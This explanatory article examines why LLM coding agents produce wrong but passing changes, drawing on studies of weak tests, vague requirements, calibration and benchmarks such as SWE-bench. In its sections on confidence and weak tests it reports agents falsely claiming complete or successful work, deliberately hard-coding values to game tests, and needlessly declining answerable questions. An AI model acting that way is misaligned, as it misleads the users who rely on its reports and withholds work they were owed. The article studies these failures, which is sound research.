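# How LLM coding assistants fail with weak tests, unclear requirements and unusual production deployments

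## What is the happy path for a coding assistant, and what takes it off that path?

A coding assistant is a tool that writes or changes code using a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text by training on huge amounts of it. Early assistants mostly answered questions or produced short snippets. Many current ones are coding agents, which work in a loop of reading files, editing them, running commands and deciding what to do next, then hand back a finished change. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two examples.

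In programming, the "happy path" is the course a program takes when nothing goes wrong. A coding assistant is on the happy path when the user has described the task completely, thorough tests exist, and the software runs in a common kind of environment.

Agents can do a great deal under these conditions. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes using a pre-release model from Anthropic, Sumner's employer, to move Bun, a JavaScript toolkit, to the programming language Rust. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that parallel agents translated 535,496 lines in about two days. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, though they fail 75% of complex coding tasks on the systems that run OpenAI's models. *Instructions Are Evidence,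 Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight leading models on software tasks whose instructions set out every requirement, and the models completed an average of 89.1% of them on the first attempt.

The Bun translation was close to the happy path in one respect, because the old program defined what the new one had to do, whereas most requests don't include such a reference.

### How a coding agent works

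An agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program around it. The model produces text, and the program does everything else. To document the parts, Valente (2026), in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, built a small agent called Ark. Its central loop takes 18 lines of Python, and Codex and the open-source agent OpenCode have a loop of the same design. A job runs as follows:

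1. The user writes a request. The program combines it with standing instructions, a list of the tools that the model may use and, in many projects, a file of notes on local conventions.
2. The model returns either a tool call, which asks the program to do something such as open a file, or a message to the user.
3. If it is a tool call, the program carries it out: it opens the file, searches the project, makes the edit or runs the tests. It then adds the output to the text that the model receives next.
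4. The model reads that output and chooses the next tool call, and so on, sometimes through dozens of rounds.
5. When the model returns a message without a tool call, the loop ends and the user gets the message.

Anthropic's documentation includes an example session in which the user types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The agent runs the tests and three fail. It reads the file and its tests, edits the file, and runs the tests again. All three pass, and the agent reports briefly that the bug is fixed.

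The model works only from its training and what the program has passed to it, so it can't use a log file that no tool call has opened. Early versions of Ark sometimes proposed changes to files that the model had never read, until Valente added a rule against this to the standing instructions. The model can also lose access to what it has read, because it can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Ark resends only its four latest steps in full, with a summary of the files it has read, the searches it has made and whether it has run the tests.

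The basic loop does not establish that the work is correct. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the loop for an ordinary request stops when the model judges that it has completed the task or needs more context. The closing message may therefore be a question for the user, as Bolin (2026) notes in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. A limit on the number of rounds can also end the job. Anthropic warns users that the agent stops when the work looks done, and that if it has no check to run, only the user is left to catch mistakes.

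Tests and other checks catch only the mistakes they cover. Valente gave Ark ten small maintenance tasks on a toy online shop. The agent could run one set of tests, while Valente kept another set hidden until the end. Ark solved eight tasks, and in both failures the visible tests passed. One failed task was to reject orders that lacked a customer or products. Ark's change handled the cases in the visible tests but raised the wrong kind of error when a customer record had no id field. In the other, Ark renamed a function but left one module using the old name. Ten tasks, each run once with one inexpensive model, are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show that an agent can pass every available test and still leave the work incomplete.

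### What can contradict a wrong assumption

A requirement is something the software must do. The user includes some requirements in the request (stated requirements) and leaves others out (implicit requirements), either because they seem too obvious to mention or because the user does not know about them. The code has to behave in some way even where the request leaves a point open, so the agent has to ask the user, look for the answer or assume one.

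DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, saw a clear example of this while building more than 15 applications with five coding tools in November 2025. An agent adding automatic summaries to a journal app needed an access key for an outside service, and it put in a placeholder instead of asking for the real key. The call failed, and the app showed a stock sentence, "Today was a good day…", instead of a summary. The models behind those tools are now a year old, so this case is weak evidence of how often current agents do this.

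While it is still working, the agent can correct an assumption using three things: the request, the tests, and the environment where it can run code.

The agent can reread the request and ask the user for missing information, but users can only supply what they know. According to DAPLab, users, especially those who do not read code, describe what they see on the screen, while the agent works from the underlying files.

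A test suite is a set of programs that run the software on chosen inputs and check the results. The test oracle is whatever decides whether a result is right, often just an expected value that somebody wrote into the test. Test coverage is the share of the code that the tests execute. People can easily read too much into high coverage, because it doesn't measure how well the tests check the results.

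In one of DAPLab's examples, a shop takes 10% off the whole cart when the order exceeds $40, but the agent writes code that takes 10% off each item costing more than $40. Suppose the only test buys one $50 item and expects a total of $45. Both versions return $45, so the wrong one passes even if the test covers 100% of the lines in the discount code. A test with two $30 items would reveal the error, since the correct total is $54 and the agent's code would charge $60.

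The environment is the machine on which the code runs, together with its settings, permissions, data and connected services. During development, this is often the programmer's own computer or a disposable copy of the project. Ark works in a temporary copy and can run one fixed test command. Claude Code can run any command the user could type, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. Running the code eliminates many wrong assumptions, because a missing library or misspelt function name produces an error message that goes back into the loop.

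Deployment means putting software into the environment where people use it. Production is the live environment that serves real users and holds real data. Its servers, settings, permissions and data can differ from those on the development machine, and developers find out late whether the code works there. In its training material, Anthropic describes the traditional delays as minutes for automated checks, days for a human tester and weeks for production. A latent defect is an error in released code that has not yet caused a visible failure.

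Any of these sources can contradict an assumption only if it gives a different result when the assumption is false and the agent looks at that result. If the request leaves the point open, and the tests pass and the code runs without errors whether or not the assumption is true, the agent has no reason to reconsider, and the assumption stays in the finished change.

The sources can also be wrong in the same way. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of coding agents on the code-hosting site GitHub, describes an agent that works until the tests pass "if they exist", and adds that the agent may have the job of writing them. If it writes them from its own reading of the request, a misreading can end up in both the code and the tests.

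### A retry that charges the customer twice

Liu and colleagues present a benchmark of tasks with incomplete instructions. Their paper opens with an online shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The checkout sends a payment to a payment service and gives up when no answer arrives in time. The user asks the agent to "Add a retry module to pay again".

The shop's request logs show that in most cases where the payment service didn't respond, it had charged the customer and only the response went missing. The user assumed that these payments hadn't happened. An agent that builds exactly what the user asked for will charge those customers a second time, which violates the implicit requirement to charge each order exactly once.

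Engineers have long known that a caller often cannot tell whether it is safe to retry a failed request. *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency*, an article by Leach for the payment company Stripe, lists three ways a call to a server can fail: the connection may never open, it may break while the server is working, or the server may finish the job but lose the connection before it can report back. Stripe's remedy is the idempotency key, a unique label that the caller attaches to a payment and sends again with each retry. If the service has already carried out the payment with that label, it returns the stored result instead of charging again. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, takes a more cautious approach in the documentation for one of its tools, which gives charging a card as an example of a step to run at most once, with retries disabled.

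So the user's plan could have worked. If a service supports such keys, a retry is safe when it reuses the original key, but not when it has no key or uses a new one each time.

Now suppose, again purely as an illustration, that the project has a test for the retry. Nobody wants a test to charge real cards, so it uses a fake payment service, a few lines of code that stand in for the real one. The fake imitates a timeout by raising an error on the first call, before it has recorded any charge. The same retry code then leads to different results in the test and in production:

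| | Fake service in the test | Live service |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt | Records no charge, then times out | Charges the card, but the reply never arrives |
| What the shop's code receives | A timeout error | A timeout error |
| Retry | Records a charge and confirms it | Charges the card again and confirms it |
| Charges for one order | 1 | 2 |

The test passes because whoever wrote the fake made the same assumption as the user. It would still pass if it executed every line of the retry code and checked for exactly one charge.

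The user could have exposed the error by adding one sentence to the request, saying that the shop must never charge an order twice. The agent could also have asked whether timed-out payments sometimes go through. With only a partial understanding, the user might well have answered "I don't know", but the question could still have led somebody to check the payment records.

A small change to the fake, recording the charge before raising the timeout, would have been enough for the test suite to catch the double charge. The test would have counted two charges and failed, and the agent would have seen the failure in the output of its next test run. This works only if the test counts charges, because a test that only checks whether the order ends up marked as paid would miss the double charge with either fake.

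Liu and colleagues contrast the agent that follows the instruction literally with one that, given the same instruction, reads the payment records before it delivers anything, finds that the timed-out order has already gone through, and completes it with a single charge. Whether an agent can do this depends on where the records are. Ark would find them only if somebody had saved them among the project's files, whereas an agent with a terminal might be able to query the live system, given permission. Testing the retry on the live service would also reveal the mistake, but it would charge a real customer twice. Anthropic warns that Claude Code can undo its edits to files but not its actions on databases and other remote systems, which is a good reason for developers to test against a fake service.

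## Why does the assistant guess with confidence?

An agent that builds the payment retry exactly as requested guesses that a payment without a reply never happened, then presents the change as finished work. Two common explanations for such guesses are what the model learned from its training data and how developers score its answers. Researchers have also measured how well models judge their own chance of success, and the results are mostly poor.

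### Defaults from the training data

A language model writes code one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, using patterns it learned in training. Suppose a library renamed its function `load` to `read` last year. Most public code still uses `load`, so the model is more likely to write `load` unless something in the request or the project points to the newer version. The same process would favour the usual date format, port number or interpretation of a timeout.

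Library versions are a well-studied case. The functions that a library offers to other programs form its API (application programming interface). Maintainers mark part of an API as deprecated when they advise against using it, often before they remove it. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues, who found that models used deprecated APIs at rates of 25% to 38% across eight Python libraries. The main reason was the age of the training data, according to *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026), which also summarises three benchmarks of version-specific code:

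- VersiCode covers 300 libraries and 2,207 versions. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored more than 50 points lower on it than on standard coding benchmarks.
- GitChameleon has 116 Python problems, each of which requires a particular library version. GPT-4o solved 39.9% of them with ten attempts at each.
- On LibEvolutionEval, accuracy fell for recently released versions, which the training data covers thinly.

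The LibEvolutionEval result is the most direct evidence for the explanation because it links errors to how much the model could have learned about a version. *Stdlib or Third-Party?* (2026) cites a study by Yu and colleagues in which models did better on tasks that needed only Python's built-in library, which changes little, than on tasks that needed outside libraries. This also supports the explanation, but less strongly, since the tasks that needed outside libraries may simply be harder. A company's private library would probably cause even more trouble because public training data contains none of it, but this is an inference from the results on new versions.

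The usual answer can also require a newer library version than the one installed. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) introduces VersionExec, a benchmark built around functions that disappear, change name or behave differently when a project returns to an older version of a library. It runs each generated program under both versions and excludes every task whose solution passed under both.

Models also call functions that don't exist, recommend packages that nobody has published, and import real packages under the wrong name, according to studies reviewed in *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code* (2026). Running the code exposes many of these mistakes. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of 34 practitioners and researchers, who said that adding information to the prompt often fixed invented objects.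 The respondents found unconfirmed assumptions, misunderstandings and forgotten edge cases harder to diagnose. A function that keeps its name but changes its behaviour is also hard to diagnose, because the program still runs.

Experiments therefore support this explanation for library versions. They are weaker evidence of how often current agents are misled in this way. Current agents can open the installed library and run its code, but many of the published figures come from older models that completed code without that help. Even when models have the right documentation, they do not always follow it.

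The explanation is plausible for settings, business rules and other conventions, but much less evidence supports it there. Some guesses do not look like conventions. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026), an agent working in a company's business-management software assumed, with no evidence in the system, that damaged LED boards had to go in the fridge, and wrote working code based on that assumption.

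### Scoring that rewards a guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that most tests of language models reward guessing. Suppose a right answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, the expected score is *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p* for answering and 0 for declining. Answering is therefore better whenever *p* is above zero.

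When wrong answers are penalized, the model should answer only if it is likely enough to be right. If a wrong answer loses *c* points and the model has probability *p* of being right, the expected score of answering is *p* − *c*(1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). With a penalty of 1 point, the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. With a penalty of 3 points, the threshold is 75%.

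As an illustration, take a model that knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a one-in-four chance on each of the rest:

| | Answers everything | Answers only what it knows |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 70 | 60 |
| Wrong | 30 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 40 |
| Score with no penalty | 70 | 60 |
| Score with 1 point off per wrong answer | 40 | 60 |

A leaderboard without a penalty would rank the guesser higher, although it gave 30 wrong answers.

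Most coding benchmarks give no credit for expressing uncertainty. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) includes SWE-bench, a widely used set of real repair tasks, among those that don't. The usual score is the share of tasks in which the agent's final code changes pass the tests. An agent that correctly reports a missing requirement and stops therefore gets the same zero as one that breaks the program.

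The arithmetic shows what a model should do to maximise its score, and *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) tests how the scoring used in training affects guessing in practice. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with a reward of 1 for either a correct answer or an admission of uncertainty, and 0 for a wrong answer. Before this training the model rarely declined to answer. Afterwards it declined 55.2% of the questions in one factual test and 27.5% in GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22.3% to 40.2% in the factual test and from 49.4% to 60.9% in GPQA. The total number of correct answers fell by less than 15% in relative terms.

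*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that developers can adjust this trade-off by changing the size of the reward for "I don't know". A moderate reward reduced wrong answers considerably without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

Both experiments used questions with short answers, so they do not show that the same incentive explains guesses in code. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* offers a related explanation for coding. Its agent received an error message for every misspelt field or bad import, but nothing when it broke a company policy. It almost always reported success. The paper suggests that training full of passing tests and resolved errors teaches a model to treat code that runs as a finished task. This explanation fits the behaviour, but the researchers did not test it by varying the training.

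### Stated confidence and actual success

A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. For example, it should complete about 80% of the tasks to which it gives an 80% chance of success. A well-calibrated model may still be unable to tell likely successes from likely failures. If it completes 70% of its tasks and gives each one a 70% chance, it is well calibrated overall, but its estimates don't help in choosing which patches to inspect. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) found that the reverse also happens in models of code, where a signal can be useful for ranking results but unsafe to read as a probability.

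*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested how well models from three families could predict their success on 1,140 short Python tasks before trying them. Every model was overconfident, though most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. Ten models then attempted 499 longer repair tasks and gave a new estimate after every step. Only four of the ten were significantly better at the end than at the start at predicting which tasks they would solve, even though they had learned more about each task by then. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked.

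*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 harder tasks, which required changes to four files on average. One copy of a model wrote the patch. A second copy, which could read the patch and the project but not run anything, estimated the chance that the patch was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
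| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

The ranking score is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than chance. It is useful here because hard tasks exaggerate overconfidence. A model that always answered "75%" would look badly overconfident on these tasks but about right on an easier set where it solved three in four. The ranking score does not depend on difficulty in this way, and it was also poor.

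Seeing a finished patch seems to make the model's estimate of success less accurate. On a task to support a new dark-mode setting in a web browser, the model gave a 45% chance of success before any code existed. It correctly identified the main risk, which was that the patch might use the wrong name for a setting in an outside component. After reading a plausible patch, it gave 82%, but the patch failed. Across all three models, estimates made beforehand ranked tasks slightly better than estimates made afterwards, although with 100 tasks the individual differences were not statistically significant.

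Kaddour and colleagues also told the reviewing copy to look for bugs before giving its estimate. The share of failed patches given an estimate of 70% or more dropped from 72% to 45%. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction lowered the estimates for good and bad patches about equally, so the model became more pessimistic but no better at telling them apart. For the other two models, the estimates fell more for bad patches than for good ones, but again the sample was too small to be sure.

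The model's internal probabilities offer little more help. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) tested 17 measures of uncertainty, taken during or after generation, on four small open models. The best measure for each combination of model and benchmark had a ranking score between 0.60 and 0.70, and no single measure was best for every combination. In one example, the model was about equally confident in a correct program that compared every pair of items in a list and a faulty one that compared only neighbours. Token probabilities measure how expected each piece of text is, so they can miss a fault in what the whole program does. These models are far weaker than current commercial ones, so the exact scores may not carry over.

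Most users see an agent's closing message but never a probability, and the message can be just as misleading. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs ended with a report that claimed a complete review or failed to mention the gap. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that had to replace text fields with a dropdown menu. It updated one form and, after the build passed, reported that all changes were in place, but separate controls on the same page still used text fields.

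Newer models differ a good deal in how often they report their own failures. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), agents wrote code to control a robot and then stated whether they had succeeded. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reported failure in 70.0% of its failed attempts and wrongly claimed success in 15.0%. Two systems using Anthropic's Opus models reported failure in 36.8% and 29.3% of theirs, and claimed success in 34.2% and 26.8%. The remaining failed attempts ended without a claim. GPT-6 Astra's percentages are based on only 20 failed attempts.

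### How often leading models guess at facts

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, regularly measures guessing with a test of factual questions that a model may decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as:

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The formula excludes correct answers, so a rate of 50% means that when a model failed to give the correct answer, it gave a wrong one half the time, not that half of all its answers were wrong. The following figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). The Gemini models ran at high reasoning effort and the others at maximum.

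| Model | Month (2026) | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | October | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 59% |

Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly. Its 11% rate applies to the other 42%, so it gave about 5 wrong answers per 100 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 50% and a net score (right answers minus wrong ones) of 48, which works out to about 65 right answers and 17 wrong ones per 100 questions, more of both than Carbon.

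The rate can change sharply between models from the same developer. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that it fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. These figures predate an October revision of the question set, so they are not strictly comparable with the table. A drop of this size suggests that guessing depends partly on training choices, but the figures do not show what OpenAI changed.

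The test measures recall of facts rather than coding, even in its questions about software engineering, and a coding agent can often look up what it does not remember. The rate is also a poor guide to coding ability. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon have very different rates, but they scored 62 and 59 on the company's index of coding agents.

### The case for guessing

Many guesses are right. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) tested 18 models on the 500 Python tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and each solved between 64.0% and 89.4% of them. Any patch involves dozens of choices that nobody specified, from variable names to the wording of an error message, and in most of these tasks the models chose well enough to pass the tests. A tool that stopped to confirm each choice would be slower than writing the code by hand. In explaining its own test, Artificial Analysis (2025)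 says that a model should never make up facts, but that an attempt that might not work can be useful when coding a new feature.

Caution also has a measurable downside. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) instructed older OpenAI models to decline when they lacked evidence. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini then stopped making things up in a 50-question test, but they also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. The test is small and doesn't involve code, but a similar share of needless refusals would annoy programmers.

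An agent should act on a guess only if its confidence is above *c*/(1 + *c*), where *c* is the harm from a wrong guess divided by the benefit of a right one. If it guesses a function name and a mistake would stop the program with an error a second later, *c* is close to zero and guessing is sensible. If a wrong retry would charge customers twice, *c* might be 50, and the agent should be more than 98% sure before it retries without checking the records or asking.

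To follow such a rule, an agent needs a realistic estimate of *p*. Barkan and colleagues tested this by offering models nine coding contracts, one at a time, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. They chose tasks so that a model could solve about half of them, and they told it the result of each contract it accepted. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates, but the estimates were too high. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour after repeated failures and made a profit of about zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profits rose because it turned down more work. It did not get better at telling which tasks it could do.

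## How do wrong changes pass when tests are weak?

Coding agents are poor judges of their own patches (proposed changes to existing code), so they and their users rely heavily on tests. A wrong patch can pass because the tests never run the faulty code, or because they run it and accept the result anyway. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) calls the first weakness a coverage gap and the second a semantic blind spot.

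### Code that the tests never run

Seaborn is a Python library for drawing charts. A request to its developers asked for a curve-fitting function to cope with missing data, and an agent from IBM produced a patch that Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, use as an example. In simplified form, the patch and the project's test look like this:

```python
def fit_curve(x, y):
    x = drop_missing(x)
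    y = drop_missing(y)
    if len(x) != len(y):
        raise ValueError("lengths differ")
    return polynomial_fit(x, y)

def test_missing_data():
    with_gaps = fit_curve([1, None, 3, 4], [2, None, 6, 8])
    assert with_gaps == fit_curve([1, 3, 4], [2, 6, 8])
```

The test data has gaps in both columns, so the lengths match and the line that raises the error never runs. If a value is missing from `x` alone, which is common in real data, the function stops with an error instead of fitting the curve. A coverage report would show that the tests never ran that line, and the patch would fail a second test with a gap in only one column.

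### Code that the tests run without exposing the fault

The other example comes from Django, a framework for building websites. The task was to hand a database password to another program through an environment variable, a named setting that must contain text. Simplified again:

```python
def client_settings(password):
    env = {}
    if password:
        env["PGPASSWORD"] = password   # should be str(password)
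    return env

def test_password():
    env = client_settings("secret")
    assert env["PGPASSWORD"] == "secret"
```

Django's test runs every line, but it tries only one password, for which the result is right. If somebody has stored the password as the number 1234, Python fails to start the other program. Yu, Cao and colleagues found 25 patches that didn't convert the password to text and still passed the test.

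Coverage is 100% here, so a coverage report doesn't reveal the problem. The same was true of the discount code that charged the wrong total. Both cases need a test with a different input. Sometimes the input is fine but the check is too loose. For example, a test that checked only whether `PGPASSWORD` was present would pass even if the function stored the wrong password.

Agents sometimes game tests deliberately, for example by hard-coding the values that a test expects, and weak tests let those patches through too.

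### How many passing patches are wrong?

The number of wrong changes that pass depends on how often the agent makes mistakes as well as on the tests. Let *p* be the probability that a patch is wrong, and *d* the probability that the tests catch a wrong patch. Assume for now that correct patches always pass.

Wrong patches that pass then make up *p*(1 − *d*) of all patches, and correct ones make up 1 − *p*. The share of wrong patches among those that pass is therefore:

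*p*(1 − *d*) ÷ (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*)

Take 100 patches of which 30 are wrong. If the tests catch 90% of the wrong ones, 3 get through alongside 70 correct patches, and 3 out of 73 is about 4%. If the tests catch only 40%, 18 get through, and 18 out of 88 is about 20%. On a hard task, where 80 of the 100 patches are wrong, the same tests give much worse results:

| | Tests catch 90% of wrong patches | Tests catch 40% |
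|---|---|---|
| 30% of patches are wrong | 4% of passing patches are wrong | 20% |
| 80% of patches are wrong | 29% | 71% |

A team that has learned to trust its tests on routine work can easily trust them too much when it gives the agent harder work. With the same tests, 29% of passing changes contain an error on harder work, compared with 4% on routine work.

Tests can also reject correct patches, because they may require a detail that nobody requested, such as the exact wording of an error message. This further raises the share of wrong patches among those that pass. If the tests catch 90% of wrong patches on the hard task but also reject a quarter of the correct ones, 8 wrong patches and 15 correct ones pass, and the wrong share rises from 29% to 35%.

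The value of *d* also depends on which mistakes the agent tends to make. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines the strength of a test suite as the range of plausible wrong behaviour it can reject. Tests that catch every crash may have a high *d* for an agent whose mistakes usually cause crashes, but a low *d* for an agent that always writes code that runs but sometimes misunderstands the request.

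### Retrying until the tests pass

An agent rarely stops at the first failed test. Suppose that it discards each failing patch and starts again, with the same *p* and *d* every time. The share of wrong patches among the passing ones stays the same, but many more tasks end with a pass. Here are the results for 100 hard tasks with *p* = 0.8 and *d* = 0.9:

| | One attempt | Retry until the tests pass |
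|---|---|---|
| Correct patch, tests pass | 20 | 71 |
| Wrong patch, tests pass | 8 | 29 |
| Tests fail | 72 | 0 |

Retrying produces 51 more correct patches, but it also turns 21 visible failures into unnoticed errors. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) points out that repeated attempts cannot reduce the probability that a passing solution is wrong, so accuracy has a ceiling no matter how much computing power the user pays for.

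Retrying also raises the share of wrong patches among those that pass when some tasks are easy and others hard. Suppose an agent's patches are wrong 30% of the time on 100 easy tasks and 80% of the time on 100 hard ones, and the tests catch 90% of wrong patches. After one attempt at each task, 101 patches pass, and 11 of them (11%) are wrong. If the agent retries until every task passes, about 33 of the 200 patches (16%) are wrong. The share rises because most early passes come from easy tasks, while later ones come mainly from hard tasks, where a passing patch is more likely to be wrong.

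Stroebl and colleagues tested this on short Python exercises that had both an ordinary test suite and a much larger one. Solutions that passed the ordinary suite failed the larger one more often when they came from weaker models, as the formula predicts. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) found the same relationship on three sets of programming problems. Stroebl and colleagues also gave each correct solution one point and subtracted points for wrong solutions that passed. The score was often highest with fewer than ten attempts, even when computing was free. For weak models, it could be highest with no attempts at all if a wrong solution lost more points than a correct one earned. The experiment used models that are now old, such as Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, but the arithmetic applies to newer ones.

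In practice, agents usually revise a failing patch instead of starting again, and the revision may fix the underlying fault or only the case in the test. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025) studied this on 449 repair tasks, using tests that another program had generated from the task descriptions. Before any revision, 229 patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed these tests, but 50 of them (21.8%) failed the benchmark's hidden tests. Of the 176 GPT-4o patches that passed the generated tests, 58 (33.0%) failed the hidden ones.

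*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares these figures with the results after the models revised their code against the visible tests. The shares rose to 64 of 251 (25.5%) and 71 of 198 (35.9%). The increases are small, but more than half of the extra passes were wrong. Each model gained 22 passing patches, and the number of wrong ones rose by 14 for the first model and 13 for the second. The study covers two older models and one method of revision, so other methods may do better.

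A wrong patch can pass even the most relevant tests an agent runs. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined 893 runs by Qwen3.6-27B, a small open model. In about half of them, the first tests that the agent ran and passed were in the same file or module as the hidden tests for the task, yet 28% of these patches failed the hidden tests. With one widely used agent program, 25% to 34% of the runs that passed a test of the agent's choosing did so with a wrong patch, and only 2% to 6% later reached a correct one.

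### What stricter tests find

The main evidence on weak tests comes from SWE-bench. Each task contains a description of a real problem, a copy of the project from before the developers fixed it, and hidden tests. Most of these tests come from the change that fixed the problem, so the developers wrote them to check one particular solution, not to distinguish every possible right solution from every wrong one.

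To create SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks, OpenAI had 93 professional developers screen SWE-bench tasks, mainly for vague descriptions and tests that reject correct solutions. The screening did little to remove tasks whose tests accept wrong solutions.

UTBoost was an early attempt to find such tests automatically. GPT-4o wrote new tests for each task, and the researchers ran them on both the developers' fix and the agents' patches. When a patch behaved differently from the fix, two researchers inspected it by hand. They found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with inadequate tests. Agents had submitted 584 passing patches for these tasks, and 92 of them (15.7%) were wrong. In SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set that partly overlaps with Verified, 170 of 599 such patches (28.4%) were wrong.

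Yu, Zhu and colleagues also found a fault in the program that read the test results. When a result spanned two lines of the log, the program could record a comment as the name of a test. Correcting such faults exposed 79 wrongly accepted patches in Verified and 64 in Lite. Better tests would not have helped with these, because the program was misreading the results of the existing tests.

SWE-ABS, published in March 2026, searches for wrong patches much more aggressively. It works in two stages:

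1. GPT-5 writes tests from the problem description and the developers' fix, and then loosens any test that depends on incidental details of that fix. The system works out which lines of code affect the change or depend on it, measures which of these lines the tests miss, and asks for more tests to run them.
2. GPT-5 then writes deliberately faulty versions of the fix that still pass the original tests. Three models vote on whether each version is relevant to the task and really behaves differently from the fix. For every faulty version that gets past the new tests as well, the system writes another test to catch it.

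Yu, Cao and colleagues collected 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, all from the 30 highest-ranked agents. The stricter tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%, including at least one patch in 251 of the 500 tasks. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place. UTBoost's tests rejected only 105 of the same patches.

GPT-5's initial tests exposed wrong patches in 190 tasks. Extra tests for the missed lines raised this to 198, and the tests aimed at faulty versions raised it to 251. For these projects, checking the code's behaviour more closely was much more useful than running more of it. The researchers also examined 100 rejected patches by hand and classified 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes, which handled the main case but missed less common ones.

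The rejection rate of 19.8% may be too high. The researchers found that 53 tasks had new tests tied to details of the developers' fix, which could reject valid alternatives. They corrected these tests before calculating the main results. Excluding the 53 tasks entirely lowers the number of rejected patches to 1,683, or 15.2%.

It can also be hard to decide what counts as wrong. Wu and colleagues describe PatchDiff, a study that compared 877 passing patches with the developers' fixes on newly generated inputs. 260 of the patches behaved differently from the fixes. PatchDiff examined 77 of these by hand, judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51. In many cases the original request did not specify what the software should do.

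### Newer models and harder tasks

In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, and tried to avoid penalising valid alternative solutions. An auditing agent breaks the request into requirements, looks for any that a given patch may violate, and writes a test for each. Each test must pass on the developers' solution and fail on the patch. A second agent then rejects any test that checks for something the request does not require.

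One example is a task to let programs assign values to a list in reverse order. Assigning the list `[10, 20, 30]` to itself backwards should produce `[30, 20, 10]`, but the patch overwrites the last value before reading it and produces `[10, 20, 10]`. The official tests use a separate list as the source, so the patch never overwrites a value it still needs to read, and it passes.

Across five benchmarks, the audit rejected 1,545 of 4,487 passing patches, or 34.4%. The rate varied a lot between benchmarks, and the formula helps to explain why. If every patch that failed the official tests was wrong, and the audit found every wrong patch that passed, the published counts are enough to calculate *p* and *d*. These are the results for the three largest benchmarks:

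| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches | 1,000 | 1,462 | 6,236 |
| Passed the official tests | 805 | 751 | 2,848 |
| Passed but wrong | 61 | 219 | 1,240 |
| Wrong share of passing patches | 7.6% | 29.2% | 43.5% |
| Wrong patches overall (*p*) | 26% | 64% | 74% |
| Wrong patches caught (*d*) | 76% | 76% | 73% |

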